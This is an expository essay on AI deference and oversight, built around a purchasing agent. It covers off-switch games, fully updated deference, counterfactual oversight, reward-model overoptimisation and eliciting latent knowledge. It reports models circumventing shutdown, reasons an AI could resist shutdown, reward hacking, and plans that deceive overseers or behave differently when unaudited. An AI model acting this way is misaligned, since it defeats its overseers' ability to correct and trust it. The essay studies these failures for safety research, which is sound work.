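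Overconfidence can therefore lead an agent to act on its prediction instead of asking, even when the score counts every bad purchase in full. If the agent puts the chance of a good order at 99.9% when it is really 90%, it calculates a Δ of 0.04 instead of 4, so even a small penalty for waiting will stop it from asking. An inflated forecast has the same effect under the simple rule.

Some machine learning methods produce this certainty by design, because they keep only a single best estimate of what a person wants. In the version of the game that Benavoli and colleagues study, the human first sends the robot a set of preferences, such as which of two risotto recipes tastes better. The robot learns from these and then decides whether to act, defer or do nothing. The human is boundedly rational, meaning that cognitive limits lead to some mistaken choices. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when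 these mistakes are random, deferring is never the best choice for a robot with no uncertainty. Uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient, because a person who errs too often still isn't worth consulting.

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons, using each of four methods. The method that kept only a best estimate never deferred. The three that tracked uncertainty did defer, and differed little from one another. The researchers treat the best-estimate method as representative of an ordinary neural network. Developers can also build networks that report uncertainty, so the result counts only against using networks that give a single estimate.

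The way developers collect preferences may add to the problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, considers the common practice of showing people two answers from a language model and making them pick one. Someone who can't rank the two may choose at random and choose differently the next time. That person looks error-prone to a system learning from these choices, which weakens the system's reason to defer to them.

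Making an agent doubt everything is a poor way to get it to wait for an answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who inflates a robot's uncertainty to make it more deferential. The robot waited more readily, but it was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence, and the loss from excess doubt grew with the number of actions it could choose from. Freedman and Gleave give the example of a household robot that asks permission before it picks up a mug or rinses a plate. They prefer a robot that asks only when it is actually unsure, provided its confidence is calibrated, meaning that it is right about as often as it expects to be.

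### Fully updated deference

Uncertainty about what a person wants tends to shrink as a system observes that person. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* uses this to object to the whole approach. An AI system might think that its proper goal is one of three and that people know which one. If its programmers reach for the off switch while it is pursuing the first goal, it infers that this goal was wrong, which leaves two candidates that it considers equally likely. If no single plan serves both goals, letting the programmers take over can be its best choice, because they will pursue the right one.

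The system has an even better option, which is to avoid being switched off, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal itself. This works because people's behaviour reveals the goal, which is also why deferring to them was attractive. A system that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown even while it is still uncertain about the goal. Making the system believe that it can't learn the goal by watching people wouldn't solve the problem, because a system that believes people's behaviour doesn't depend on the goal has no reason to defer to them either.

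In the game Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyze, the human's decision is the only source of information about U. They concede at the end of their paper that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide. A purchasing agent can also learn from the record of past approvals. If it is unsure whether the manager cares more about price or delivery time, it can ask about the next order, or read five years of decisions and perhaps never need to ask.

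*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, records an exchange about this between Stuart Russell, who helped develop the off-switch game, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who defends the objection. Russell replies that the system will announce its plan and let people stop it unless it is already certain what they will decide. It will do this even if the plan is to stay on and keep observing, unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless. Russell adds that a system could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had ruled out all the better ones from the start. If they had got the goal only 0.1% wrong, he says, people would probably still fare much better than by their own efforts.

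Yudkowsky answers that the system stops gathering evidence well before it is certain, once more information isn't worth the effort of gathering. He argues that under any learning rule anyone can currently state, its best estimate of what people value would still be far off at that point. Astral Codex Ten doesn't pick a winner, but says the disagreement depends on whether the system could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that it can't correct.

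That disagreement matters less for an agent that buys chairs. Russell accepts that a system certain of the answer is indifferent between waiting and acting, so any disadvantage to waiting gives it a reason to act. An agent reaches Yudkowsky's stopping point by applying the rule for asking to one source of information after another, so it needn't be superintelligent to be fully updated in the relevant sense. It only has to judge that the next answer isn't worth the delay. If its beliefs are right by then, it will buy roughly what the manager would have approved, but if they are wrong, it will, like Carey's faulty robot, have no reason to seek the answer that would correct it.

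### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game the human knows everything relevant, which managers rarely do. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each side hold information that the other lacks. In their example, someone wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

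| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a person on version 1.0 should always refuse, because they can't tell which code they are approving and the possible crash outweighs the possible gain. A person on version 2.0 should always agree. The average payoff is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75, because people on version 1.0 get the legacy code they would have refused. So even a perfectly rational person with the same goals as the assistant can be better off when it sometimes doesn't ask.

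Part of the problem is that the assistant's question contains too little information. If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, the person would approve exactly the matching combinations and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant never loses by deferring if it can pass on everything it has observed. For the purchasing agent, this is a reason to put the price history and the alternatives in the approval request. Partial improvements are less dependable. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks if the person knows only the first digit of the version number, but when the person knows the full number, the best policy has the assistant run one type of code without asking.

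The proof also holds with the roles reversed. If the person can tell the assistant everything they know, the assistant can decide alone and the average is again 2. More generally, an assistant that knows everything the person knows never needs to ask. The outcome is the same whichever of them decides, as long as the one deciding has all the information.

### Reasons that outlast the uncertainty

In these models, a system that defers only to gain information will wait only while it expects to learn from the answer. If asking has a downside, the expected benefit of learning must also outweigh it. A manager's authority to decide could be a reason to wait even when the manager knows nothing that the system doesn't, but none of these models includes this reason.

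It is also unclear how far the theory describes current agents. The robot in the game knows that it doesn't fully know the goal it is maximising. Astral Codex Ten observes that the usual way of training AI, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, has no obvious place for that kind of uncertainty. Russell objects that this is true only of systems built on deep learning, but today's language-model agents are built that way. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes circumvented a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. A company therefore can't assume that its agent will wait for the manager just because an ideal agent would.

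Some later papers propose reasons to defer that don't fade as the system learns. In their follow-up, Benavoli and colleagues give a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh ignoring the instruction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a small set of separate utilities and proves that they keep an agent corrigible in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. A purchasing agent that gave absolute priority to getting approval would wait for it however large the discount or predictable the answer.

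## Systems designed to act on predicted approval

An agent that always waits for a person's answer can work only as fast as that person responds. A manager who faces thousands of orders a day can't think carefully about each one, so the company may be choosing between the manager's hurried answers and a good forecast of careful ones. This is the best reason to design a system that replaces human input with predictions, and Paul Christiano developed the idea into a research programme in the 2010s.

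### Approval-directed agents

In Christiano's Arbital essay on approval-directed agents, an agent called Arthur takes whichever action he expects a person called Hugh would rate highest after considering it at length. Hugh doesn't actually rate anything, so Christiano can imagine him having hours for each decision, powerful computers, a team of assistants and the benefit of hindsight. Hugh's hypothetical ratings can also cover choices too small and numerous for a person to review, such as which lines of play a chess program should examine. An AI purchasing agent of this kind would predict what the manager would think after spending an afternoon with the supplier's accounts, which should be a better guide than the manager's hurried answer.

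Arthur acts only on what looks good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits the result. In chess, he plays the moves Hugh would think are good, even when better ones exist. Christiano hopes to raise that limit gradually by having agents like Arthur help Hugh judge. Christiano also expects this design to fail more mildly. If Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur does lacklustre work, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal might have a reason to hide the mistake.

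Predicted approval may have an advantage over real approval, because an agent that tries to earn a high rating can do so by deceiving the person who gives it. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, a 2026 post that builds on a 2018 discussion by Abram Demski, describes how prediction could prevent this. The agent judges a plan to deceive Hugh, the person whose approval it predicts, by what he would think of the plan now, before the deception, and he would hate it. For example, a purchasing agent that needs a manager's real approval might learn to write misleading requests, but it would have a reason not to if it acted on a forecast of the manager's opinion of those requests.

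The same post points out that a living person can't fill this role, because a useful system might need billions or trillions of such judgments. The agent therefore needs a learned substitute for Hugh, and the post doesn't address what happens when the substitute and the real Hugh disagree. If the substitute wrongly predicts that the manager would tolerate a misleading request, the protection disappears.

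The rating scale also affects what the system does. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and thinks Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best option a 1 and everything else a 0, Arthur expects 0.99 for driving across and 0.01 for staying put, so he drives. Hugh can prevent this by rating a collapse at, say, −200, which lowers the expected rating for driving to about −1. He can also give low ratings to any crossing Arthur makes without knowing the bridge is safe. A manager's yes or no has the same flaw as the first scale, because it doesn't show how bad a wrong purchase would be.

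### The human in the counterfactual loop

Counterfactual oversight, which Christiano also calls the "human in the counterfactual loop", follows a fixed procedure whenever the system needs a person's feedback:

1. The system flips a biased coin that comes up heads 0.001% of the time, or once in 100,000 decisions.
2. On heads, it sends the decision and its context to a person, who can take as long as necessary to respond.
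3. On tails, it consults nobody.
4. In both cases, it predicts what the person would eventually say if the coin had come up heads, and acts on that prediction.

So the person's real answer doesn't determine even the decision it concerns, and may arrive long after the system has acted. It serves to train and test the predictor.

A system that makes a million decisions a day would need only about ten human reviews, and it could act in seconds without waiting for them. One person working a full day could spend 45 minutes on each review, so the system would be predicting 45-minute judgments for all million decisions. Arbital adds that the reviewer has to stay in practice, since someone who steps in once a century may forget how to do the job. One person who reviews a few decisions a day for a warehouse of thousands of machines would avoid this problem.

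Christiano also proposes a test in which researchers record the circumstances of some decisions, let people deliberate about them at length, and check whether the system or a person deciding at normal speed better predicts what they conclude. If the system predicts better, he argues, the objection to automating those decisions becomes much weaker. This seems a fair comparison, because the system would be replacing a person who decides at normal speed.

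If the predictor is good, any remaining failure comes from either a wrong prediction or a mistake the overseer would have made too. Christiano concedes that the predictor adds another way for the system to fail, but he considers it minor because ordinary oversight already depends on a working communication channel and a person who understands the situation.

### Why the sample has to be random

Reviewing randomly chosen decisions looks wasteful because most of them will be dull. The rule for asking would instead spend the manager's time on cases where the agent is unsure. Christiano himself recommended something similar in an interview with Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*. He suggested that people review the decisions where feedback would most reduce uncertainty, such as the first time a phone interrupts a call with a calendar alert. This is an efficient way to learn, but an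 agent that asks only when it is unsure never gets feedback on the predictions it is sure of, and some of those will be wrong.

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) call errors that a model makes with high confidence "unknown unknowns" in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*. They give the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs using pictures in which every dog is black and every cat is white or brown. Colour separates the two perfectly in these pictures, so the program may ignore noses and whiskers. If it does, it will confidently label a white dog as a cat. Asking people to check only the pictures the program is unsure about won't reveal the mistake.

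Statisticians and computer scientists call a closely related difficulty the *selective labels problem*, in which an earlier decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. In the standard example, from *The Selective Labels Problem*, a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases the defendant on bail. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem at a company that made small loans. The records showed whether borrowers had repaid, but not whether rejected applicants would have, so nobody could tell whether a program that would have approved those applicants was right. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes a version of the problem in medicine, where a test's measured accuracy can be biased if doctors establish the true diagnosis only for selected patients.

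The purchasing agent asks the manager only about orders it is unsure of, so the manager's answers are missing for all the others. Suppose the agent asks about 10% of orders and the manager approves 80% of those. The manager's approval rate for all orders could then be anywhere from 8% to 98%, because nobody knows what the manager would have said about the other 90%. Collecting more years of records in the same way would not narrow that range.

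De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain why the usual statistical corrections don't help. A program trained only on cases where a person's decision revealed the outcome (D = 1) estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance of outcome Y among those cases, given features X. The designers wanted P(Y | X), the chance among all cases with those features. Corrections for a skewed sample assume that every case had some chance of entering it. If a whole group had no chance, the program can only extrapolate to that group.

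Ordinary testing can also miss the damage. De-Arteaga and colleagues used records from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where staff decide which calls to investigate. They altered the data so that staff correctly screened out every case except those most likely to be investigated. A model trained only on the investigated cases then had a serious weakness that appeared only when the test included cases that had not been investigated. In the unaltered records, the effect was slight.

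The proposed remedy is to treat the staff's decision as correct wherever the staff consistently decide the same way. That would not work for an agent that skips asking people when it is sure of their answer. The hotline has a human decision for every call, but the company has none for the orders the agent was sure about, so it could fill the gap only with the agent's own predictions.

A random sample closes the gap because it gives every order some chance of review. The agent could still ask about every order it is unsure of, and also ask about a random one in a hundred of the rest, counting each random answer a hundred times in any estimate. Lakkaraju and colleagues search for confident errors faster by grouping similar cases and asking more questions about the groups where errors have already turned up. This relies on such errors clustering, as the white dogs do. Random sampling works without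 that assumption, but it takes longer to find a cluster.

### The guarantee and its conditions

Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* states that, under this design, a system that behaves well on the decisions people review must also behave well on the rest. People label a random subset of the system's decisions, and the system keeps learning from these labels while in use. The random draw happens after the system has made each decision, and the system can't predict the result, so there can be no noticeable difference between the decisions that people review and the ones they don't.

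Fresh random reviews remove two familiar weaknesses of ordinary training. A system that learned from last year's orders may fail when suppliers change, and it may have picked up coincidences that held only in last year's data. The reviews expose both problems. They also prevent a system from behaving well only when inspected, because it can't tell which decisions will be reviewed. Christiano thinks the full procedure is usually more than anyone needs, and doubts that researchers will ever have to draw samples with a cryptographic random number generator. He values it as evidence that a very robust solution exists and takes fairly few resources.

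The conditions are easy to break by accident. If the manager reviews orders only on weekdays, an agent could learn to behave differently at weekends. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* adds that the system's output must not influence the label. Otherwise a forecast can cause the outcome it predicts, as when a trusted program announces that a share price will fall and everyone sells. A manager who sees "predicted answer: approve" beside a sampled order may go along with it, so the company should hide the forecast until the manager has answered. The same post warns that a system can perform very badly while it is adjusting to a change.

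### A fault in one decision out of 10,000

Even when every condition holds, the guarantee is weak against rare faults. Suppose the agent handles 9,999 decisions out of 10,000 correctly and makes a serious mistake in the remaining one. With Christiano's illustrative audit rate of 0.001%, a person sees the fault with probability

1/10,000 × 1/100,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

for each decision, or about once in a billion decisions. By then the agent will have made the mistake about 100,000 times.

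| Share of decisions audited | Average number of decisions before an audit finds the fault | Faults that occur in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1 billion | 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 million | 100 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 10 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1 |

The manager has to review about 10,000 decisions in every row to find one fault. A lower audit rate spreads that work over a longer period, during which more faults slip through. To be 95% sure that the fault rate is below one in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 reviews without a single fault. At the lowest audit rate, those reviews would be drawn from 3 billion decisions. A firm that places 1,000 orders a day would take more than 8,000 years to make that many. A software provider that pools the reviews from ten million decisions a day would need about 300 days.

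This is consistent with Christiano's guarantee, which concerns how the system behaves on the whole. An agent that is right 99.99% of the time meets that standard, and that is acceptable if each mistake only wastes a box of paper. But average behavior is the wrong thing to measure when one mistake can empty the company's account. The audit may also come too late, since the design lets the reviewer answer long after the system has acted.

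One reply is that a capable predictor needn't have seen a mistake to avoid it. Christiano observes that someone who hears "please be careful with those boxes" can expect objections to a plan that involves dropping them, without ever having seen a box fall. This kind of inference probably prevents many rare mistakes, but the ones that remain are those where the system's general understanding of people gave the wrong answer.

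In Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano describes a version with a much higher review rate, in which a person can stop a bad action before it happens. One program, A, proposes an action, which goes ahead 99% of the time. In the other 1% of cases, a second program, B, can challenge the proposal. If it does, a person scores both the proposal and the challenge, with help from further AI assistants, and A has to propose again. If B doesn't challenge the proposal, no one reviews it, so a mistake that both programs rate as harmless goes through even in that 1% of cases. Christiano also acknowledges that people can learn from failures only when the failures aren't catastrophic, and that for some problems even a few failures are unacceptable.

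### Reward models and AI raters

The most common designed substitution happens during training, when a *reward model* learns from people's ratings and then scores outputs in the raters' place. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used one in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* because reinforcement learning can require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than people can feasibly rate.

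Their raters watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or a computer game, and chose the clip that came closer to the goal. They could also call a pair equally good or impossible to compare. The researchers then fitted a model that gives each moment a reward r̂, chosen to make the raters' answers as likely as possible under the formula

P(rater prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

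where R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. If the totals are 2 and 1, the model predicts that a rater will choose the first clip 73% of the time. The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people keep making some mistakes even on easy comparisons. Meanwhile the agent practised, with the model's predictions as its only reward, and its new behaviour supplied clips for the next comparisons.

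People rated less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Each rating took three to five seconds on average, and the experiments with real raters used between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. About an hour of rating was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which the researchers saw no obvious way to write a reward by hand.

A reward model resembles counterfactual oversight in that a few real judgments support many predicted ones, but Christiano and colleagues chose their questions differently. They trained several predictors and asked people about the clips on which the predictors disagreed most, which is a form of asking when unsure. They call this method crude and report that it worsened performance on some tasks. They also found that the agent could exploit weaknesses in the learned reward unless people kept providing new ratings during training. Exploiting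 a reward model this way is called overoptimisation.

Developers train chatbots by a similar method, using pairs of written answers instead of clips. A model learns from these comparisons to predict what raters in general prefer. It has no information about whether a particular manager wants forty chairs, so a chatbot trained on its predictions may still need to ask.

With AI-generated feedback, a language model compares the two answers instead of a person, and its choices train the reward model or score the agent directly. People may still write the judging model's instructions and check some of its verdicts, but most of the ratings are now predictions too. In the interview with Kumar, Christiano supports this approach by arguing that people will eventually be unable to judge the work unaided. An amateur chess player, for example, may criticise a strong program's move and realise later that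 the program was right. He proposes that people use a less capable system to help evaluate a more capable one, then use the more capable one to evaluate its successor, until the process is "effectively just one machine evaluating another machine’s behavior". He worries that the result could resemble a large organisation whose work is too complex for any individual to understand, and which pursues goals that people wouldn't like.

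An error early in this chain can spread through the rest. If the judging model wrongly predicts that people like confident answers, the reward model will learn to reward confidence and the agent will learn to show it, with no human rater to object. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) says that researchers can't treat AI ratings of qualities such as helpfulness or factual accuracy as the truth, but can still use them if people rate a sample of the same material.

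### Correcting many predictions with a few real answers

The method that Song and colleagues review comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It combines a large set of predictions with a small random set of cases in which researchers know both the prediction and the truth. To estimate an average, it takes the average prediction in the large set and subtracts the average error in the small one:

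estimate = average prediction − average of (prediction − real answer)

Suppose the purchasing agent predicts approval for 97% of 10,000 orders. The manager also reviews a separate random sample of 500. The agent predicted approval for 480 of these (96%), but the manager approves only 450 (90%), so the predictions were 6 percentage points too high. Subtracting 6 from 97 gives an estimated approval rate of 91%, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. The manager's 500 decisions alone would give an estimate of 90%, with a margin of 2.6 points. The manager would have to review about 780 orders to get the smaller margin without the predictions.

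The gains were sometimes larger in the scientific examples that Angelopoulos and colleagues tested. They counted how many real measurements each method needed to establish a result:

| Question | With corrected predictions | With real measurements only |
|---|---|---|
| Do certain chemical modifications of proteins occur more often in disordered regions? | 316 | 799 |
| Do more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms? | 189 | 449 |
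| Is a typical gene's expression above a set level? | 764 | 900 |
| Has the Amazon lost forest? | 21 | 35 |

They also tried using the predictions without correction. In every example, the resulting range was too narrow and missed the true value. A company would make this mistake if it reported the approvals its agent predicted as the manager's approval rate.

The correction is valid even if the predictions are poor, although poor predictions may not save any work. According to Song and colleagues, the cases with real answers must come from the same population as the others, which random selection ensures, and the predictor must not have trained on them. If it has, its errors will look smaller than they are and the margin will be too narrow. When the missing answers differed systematically from the observed ones in ways the data couldn't explain, every method they tested gave biased results,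 including the one that ignored the predictions. If an agent asks the manager only when it is unsure, the manager's answers would therefore be a poor basis for the correction.

Prediction-powered inference estimates properties of a whole population, such as an average or a trend. In the purchasing example, the company can use it to learn that the forecasts overstate approvals by about 600 in every 10,000 orders, which may be reason enough to stop relying on them. But it can't identify which orders those are. The correction gives the agent no new information about a particular order, such as one for forty chairs, and the company still doesn't know whether the manager would have refused it. The method can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects one order in 10,000, a random sample of 500 orders has a 95% chance of containing no example of it, and the correction then won't account for it.

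## How optimising predicted approval magnifies its errors

A random sample of orders can show how accurately the agent predicts the manager's approval on average. That average stops being a good guide once the agent uses its predictions to decide what to order. Suppose it drafts 100 versions of an order, with different suppliers, quantities and delivery dates, and places the one with the highest predicted approval. A version can rank first because the manager would like it, or because the agent's prediction for it is too high. The prediction for the chosen version is therefore usually more inflated than the others.

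### Half the advantage disappears

In the simplest case, the forecast for each version equals the manager's true approval, on some numerical scale, plus a random error that has nothing to do with it. If both follow normal distributions, then

expected true advantage = predicted advantage × V / (V + E)

A version's expected true advantage is its predicted advantage multiplied by V/(V + E), where an advantage is the distance above the average version, V is the variance of true approval, and E is the variance of the error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* for a system that optimises a noisy score. When V and E are equal, the fraction is one half, so if the agent predicts that its favourite version is 4 points better than average, the company should expect it to be 2 points better.

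The loss grows with the search. The table gives the expected result when V and E are equal, in standard deviations of true approval.

| Versions the agent drafts | Predicted advantage of the top version | True advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

In every row, the forecast is right on average across all the versions, but it overrates the one the agent picks, and the overestimate grows with the number of versions. An agent that knew the size of its errors could correct the figures by halving every predicted advantage, which wouldn't change which version ranks first. The correction would still affect when the agent asks, because it skips the question when its confidence passes a threshold, and the highest of 100 forecasts can easily pass that threshold by mistake.

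In this case, the company gets less than forecast, but more searching is still worthwhile because the true advantage rises along with the predicted one.

### When the search leaves familiar ground

A trained predictor tends to make larger errors on cases unlike those in its training data, and a search for extreme scores tends to lead to such cases. Suppose the manager's past orders carried discounts of up to 30%, and the manager preferred the bigger discounts. A predictor trained on those orders may predict higher approval for any bigger discount. An agent that searches thousands of listings will then find chairs at 90% off, which the manager would take as a sign that they are stolen or broken.

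Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where the extra length helps. They report that models trained with such reward models gave very long answers to questions that needed short ones. In such cases the true result can fall while the predicted one rises, which ordinary noise can't cause. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that a score that leaves out something people value fails in a similar way.

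High average accuracy offers little protection. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, study agents that practise in a learned simulator, a program that predicts how the world will respond to each action. They point out that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one step that the agent learns to repeat. They propose training the simulator against an opponent. The opponent looks for the behaviour whose predicted value differs most from its real value, and the simulator learns to shrink that largest gap:

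minimise over simulators the maximum over policies of |real value − predicted value|

In experiments on simulated control tasks, this reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. The purchasing agent would do the same by asking the manager about the orders with the most suspiciously good forecasts. A random sample contains few of those orders, and an agent that asks only when it is unsure may never ask about them.

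### The overoptimisation experiments

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in language models. Buying as many human ratings as they needed would have been too expensive, so they replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the gold model would prefer, using up to 90,000 comparisons. They then optimised a language model to score well with one of these smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

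The researchers optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the predictor picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the language model is trained over many rounds to produce higher-scoring answers. The researchers measured how far each method had shifted the model's answers using the KL divergence, K, which is zero when nothing has changed. For best-of-n, K = log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for the best of 10 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

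With d = √K, two formulas described the gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how quickly the gain grows at first, and β sets how quickly the predictor's errors overtake it. Under the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Under the second, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The predictor's own score keeps rising past both points, so it can't be used to detect them. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

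Larger predictors had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. More data also helped, although predictors trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point as a smaller model's. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

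Another remedy is to pause optimisation periodically, collect fresh ratings and train a new predictor. If α and β stay the same each time, splitting the distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the final score. Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same amount, so each extra round helps less than the last. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that retraining on new human feedback slows overoptimisation but helps less each time. Retraining also does not reduce the loss from ordinary noise.

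The main weakness of the experiment is that its "truth" was another model, so it measures how far one model drifts from a second. Two reward models built in similar ways may share mistakes that a person would notice. Gao and colleagues also do not account for any difference between the ratings people give and what they want.

### Newer results, mostly with model judges

The same pattern has appeared with other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality, that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted methods that train a model directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a best-of-n test in which three reward models each picked from up to 405 answers. The standard model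 scored its own picks higher than the other two scored theirs, but a separate gold model rated the standard model's picks lowest.

Many developers now have a language model grade answers against a written list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions using a cheap judge of this kind. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It had fallen by step 600, while the cheap judge's score went on climbing to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

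The stronger judge may have biases of its own. Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias would raise or lower its whole curve, but couldn't make the curve fall while the other one rose. They concede that this doesn't rule out errors that change as the model changes. To limit the decline, they ignore a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so that the model can't rely on any one of them. This raised the late scores by up to 3 points on the medical questions and 7 on the science ones, but scores in the main science runs still fell 16 to 18 points from their peak.

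How hard a system can safely optimise depends on how much people have told it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work this out for a predictor trained on M comparisons. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min{log M, K}

Optimisation beyond K ≈ log M adds nothing and risks making things worse. Because the limit is logarithmic, more data raises it slowly. By this formula, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases the largest possible gain by only about a quarter. Aouad and colleagues proved the result for a simplified model, then found that it closely fitted tests with predictors of up to 4 billion parameters. A single model again served as the rater, this time with 70 billion parameters.

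Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, a paper from October 2026, use ratings from people. They ask whether a developer can forecast the benefit of optimising a score before doing it. Their method needs a few hundred items that at least two people have rated, and it estimates

human gain ≈ A√K + BK

This has the same shape as the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues, since √K is d. A measures how well the score tracks human ratings overall. B captures what happens among high-scoring items, which optimisation favours, and a negative B means the gain is starting to level off. Two scores can track human ratings equally well overall and still differ in B, so overall agreement isn't enough to predict the benefit.

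Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the items in each dataset and tested the forecast on the rest. For machine-written summaries, they used one person's ratings as the score and other people's ratings as the truth. At K = 0.10, the actual gain averaged 0.215, and the forecast missed it by 0.017 on average, or by 0.031 without the B term. When GPT-4o supplied the score, the actual gain averaged 0.068 and the forecast missed it by 0.012.

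These tests gave more weight to existing items with high scores and generated no new ones. They also stopped at K = 0.10, which is very light optimisation. Picking the better of two answers already takes K to about 0.19, and only 4 of the 2,101 best-of-n cases examined fell within the tested range. In a trial with actual training, a model gained about half as much as ideal reweighting would have at the same K, though a reward model measured that gain. A company could therefore use the method to decide whether to optimise slightly for predicted approval, but not to find out what happens when an agent picks the best of 100 drafts. No experiment in this group follows real people's ratings past the peak, so the decline is well established for model judges but only extrapolated to human ones.

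### A perfect forecast of a mistaken person

All of these failures come from wrong forecasts, but a correct forecast can also lead to a bad outcome if the person it predicts is mistaken. Suppose a fraudulent supplier has a convincing website and forged references, and the manager would approve an order from it. An agent that correctly predicts this approval and places the order still loses the company's money. A better predictor wouldn't prevent this, and neither would an audit in which the manager reviews the order, because the manager would approve it. If the agent searches for whatever the manager would approve most strongly, it may come to favour suppliers that are good at looking honest.

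*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this problem with an AI system that controls a vault's many sensors and motors to protect a diamond. The system can predict what the camera will show after any plan. People judge these predicted videos, a model learns to forecast their judgments, and the system carries out the plan with the best forecast. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or that shows the camera a false picture, produces the same reassuring video as one that keeps the diamond safe.

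The predictor must have represented the swap in some form, or it couldn't have predicted the video. The researchers therefore want to train a *reporter*, an added component that uses the predictor's internal information to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. Two very different reporters would do well in this training:

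- The *direct translator* finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

A human simulator, which predicts what people would say, and a translator, which reports what the AI knows, give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened. Once a plan is good enough to fool people, the human simulator reports that the diamond the AI is meant to protect is safe, even if it's gone. If the people who label the training cases ever make mistakes, training will favour the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes and the translator doesn't.

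This also limits the protection against deception that approval-directed agents seemed to have. That protection works only if the overseer can recognise a deceptive plan from its description, which nobody can do in the vault example.

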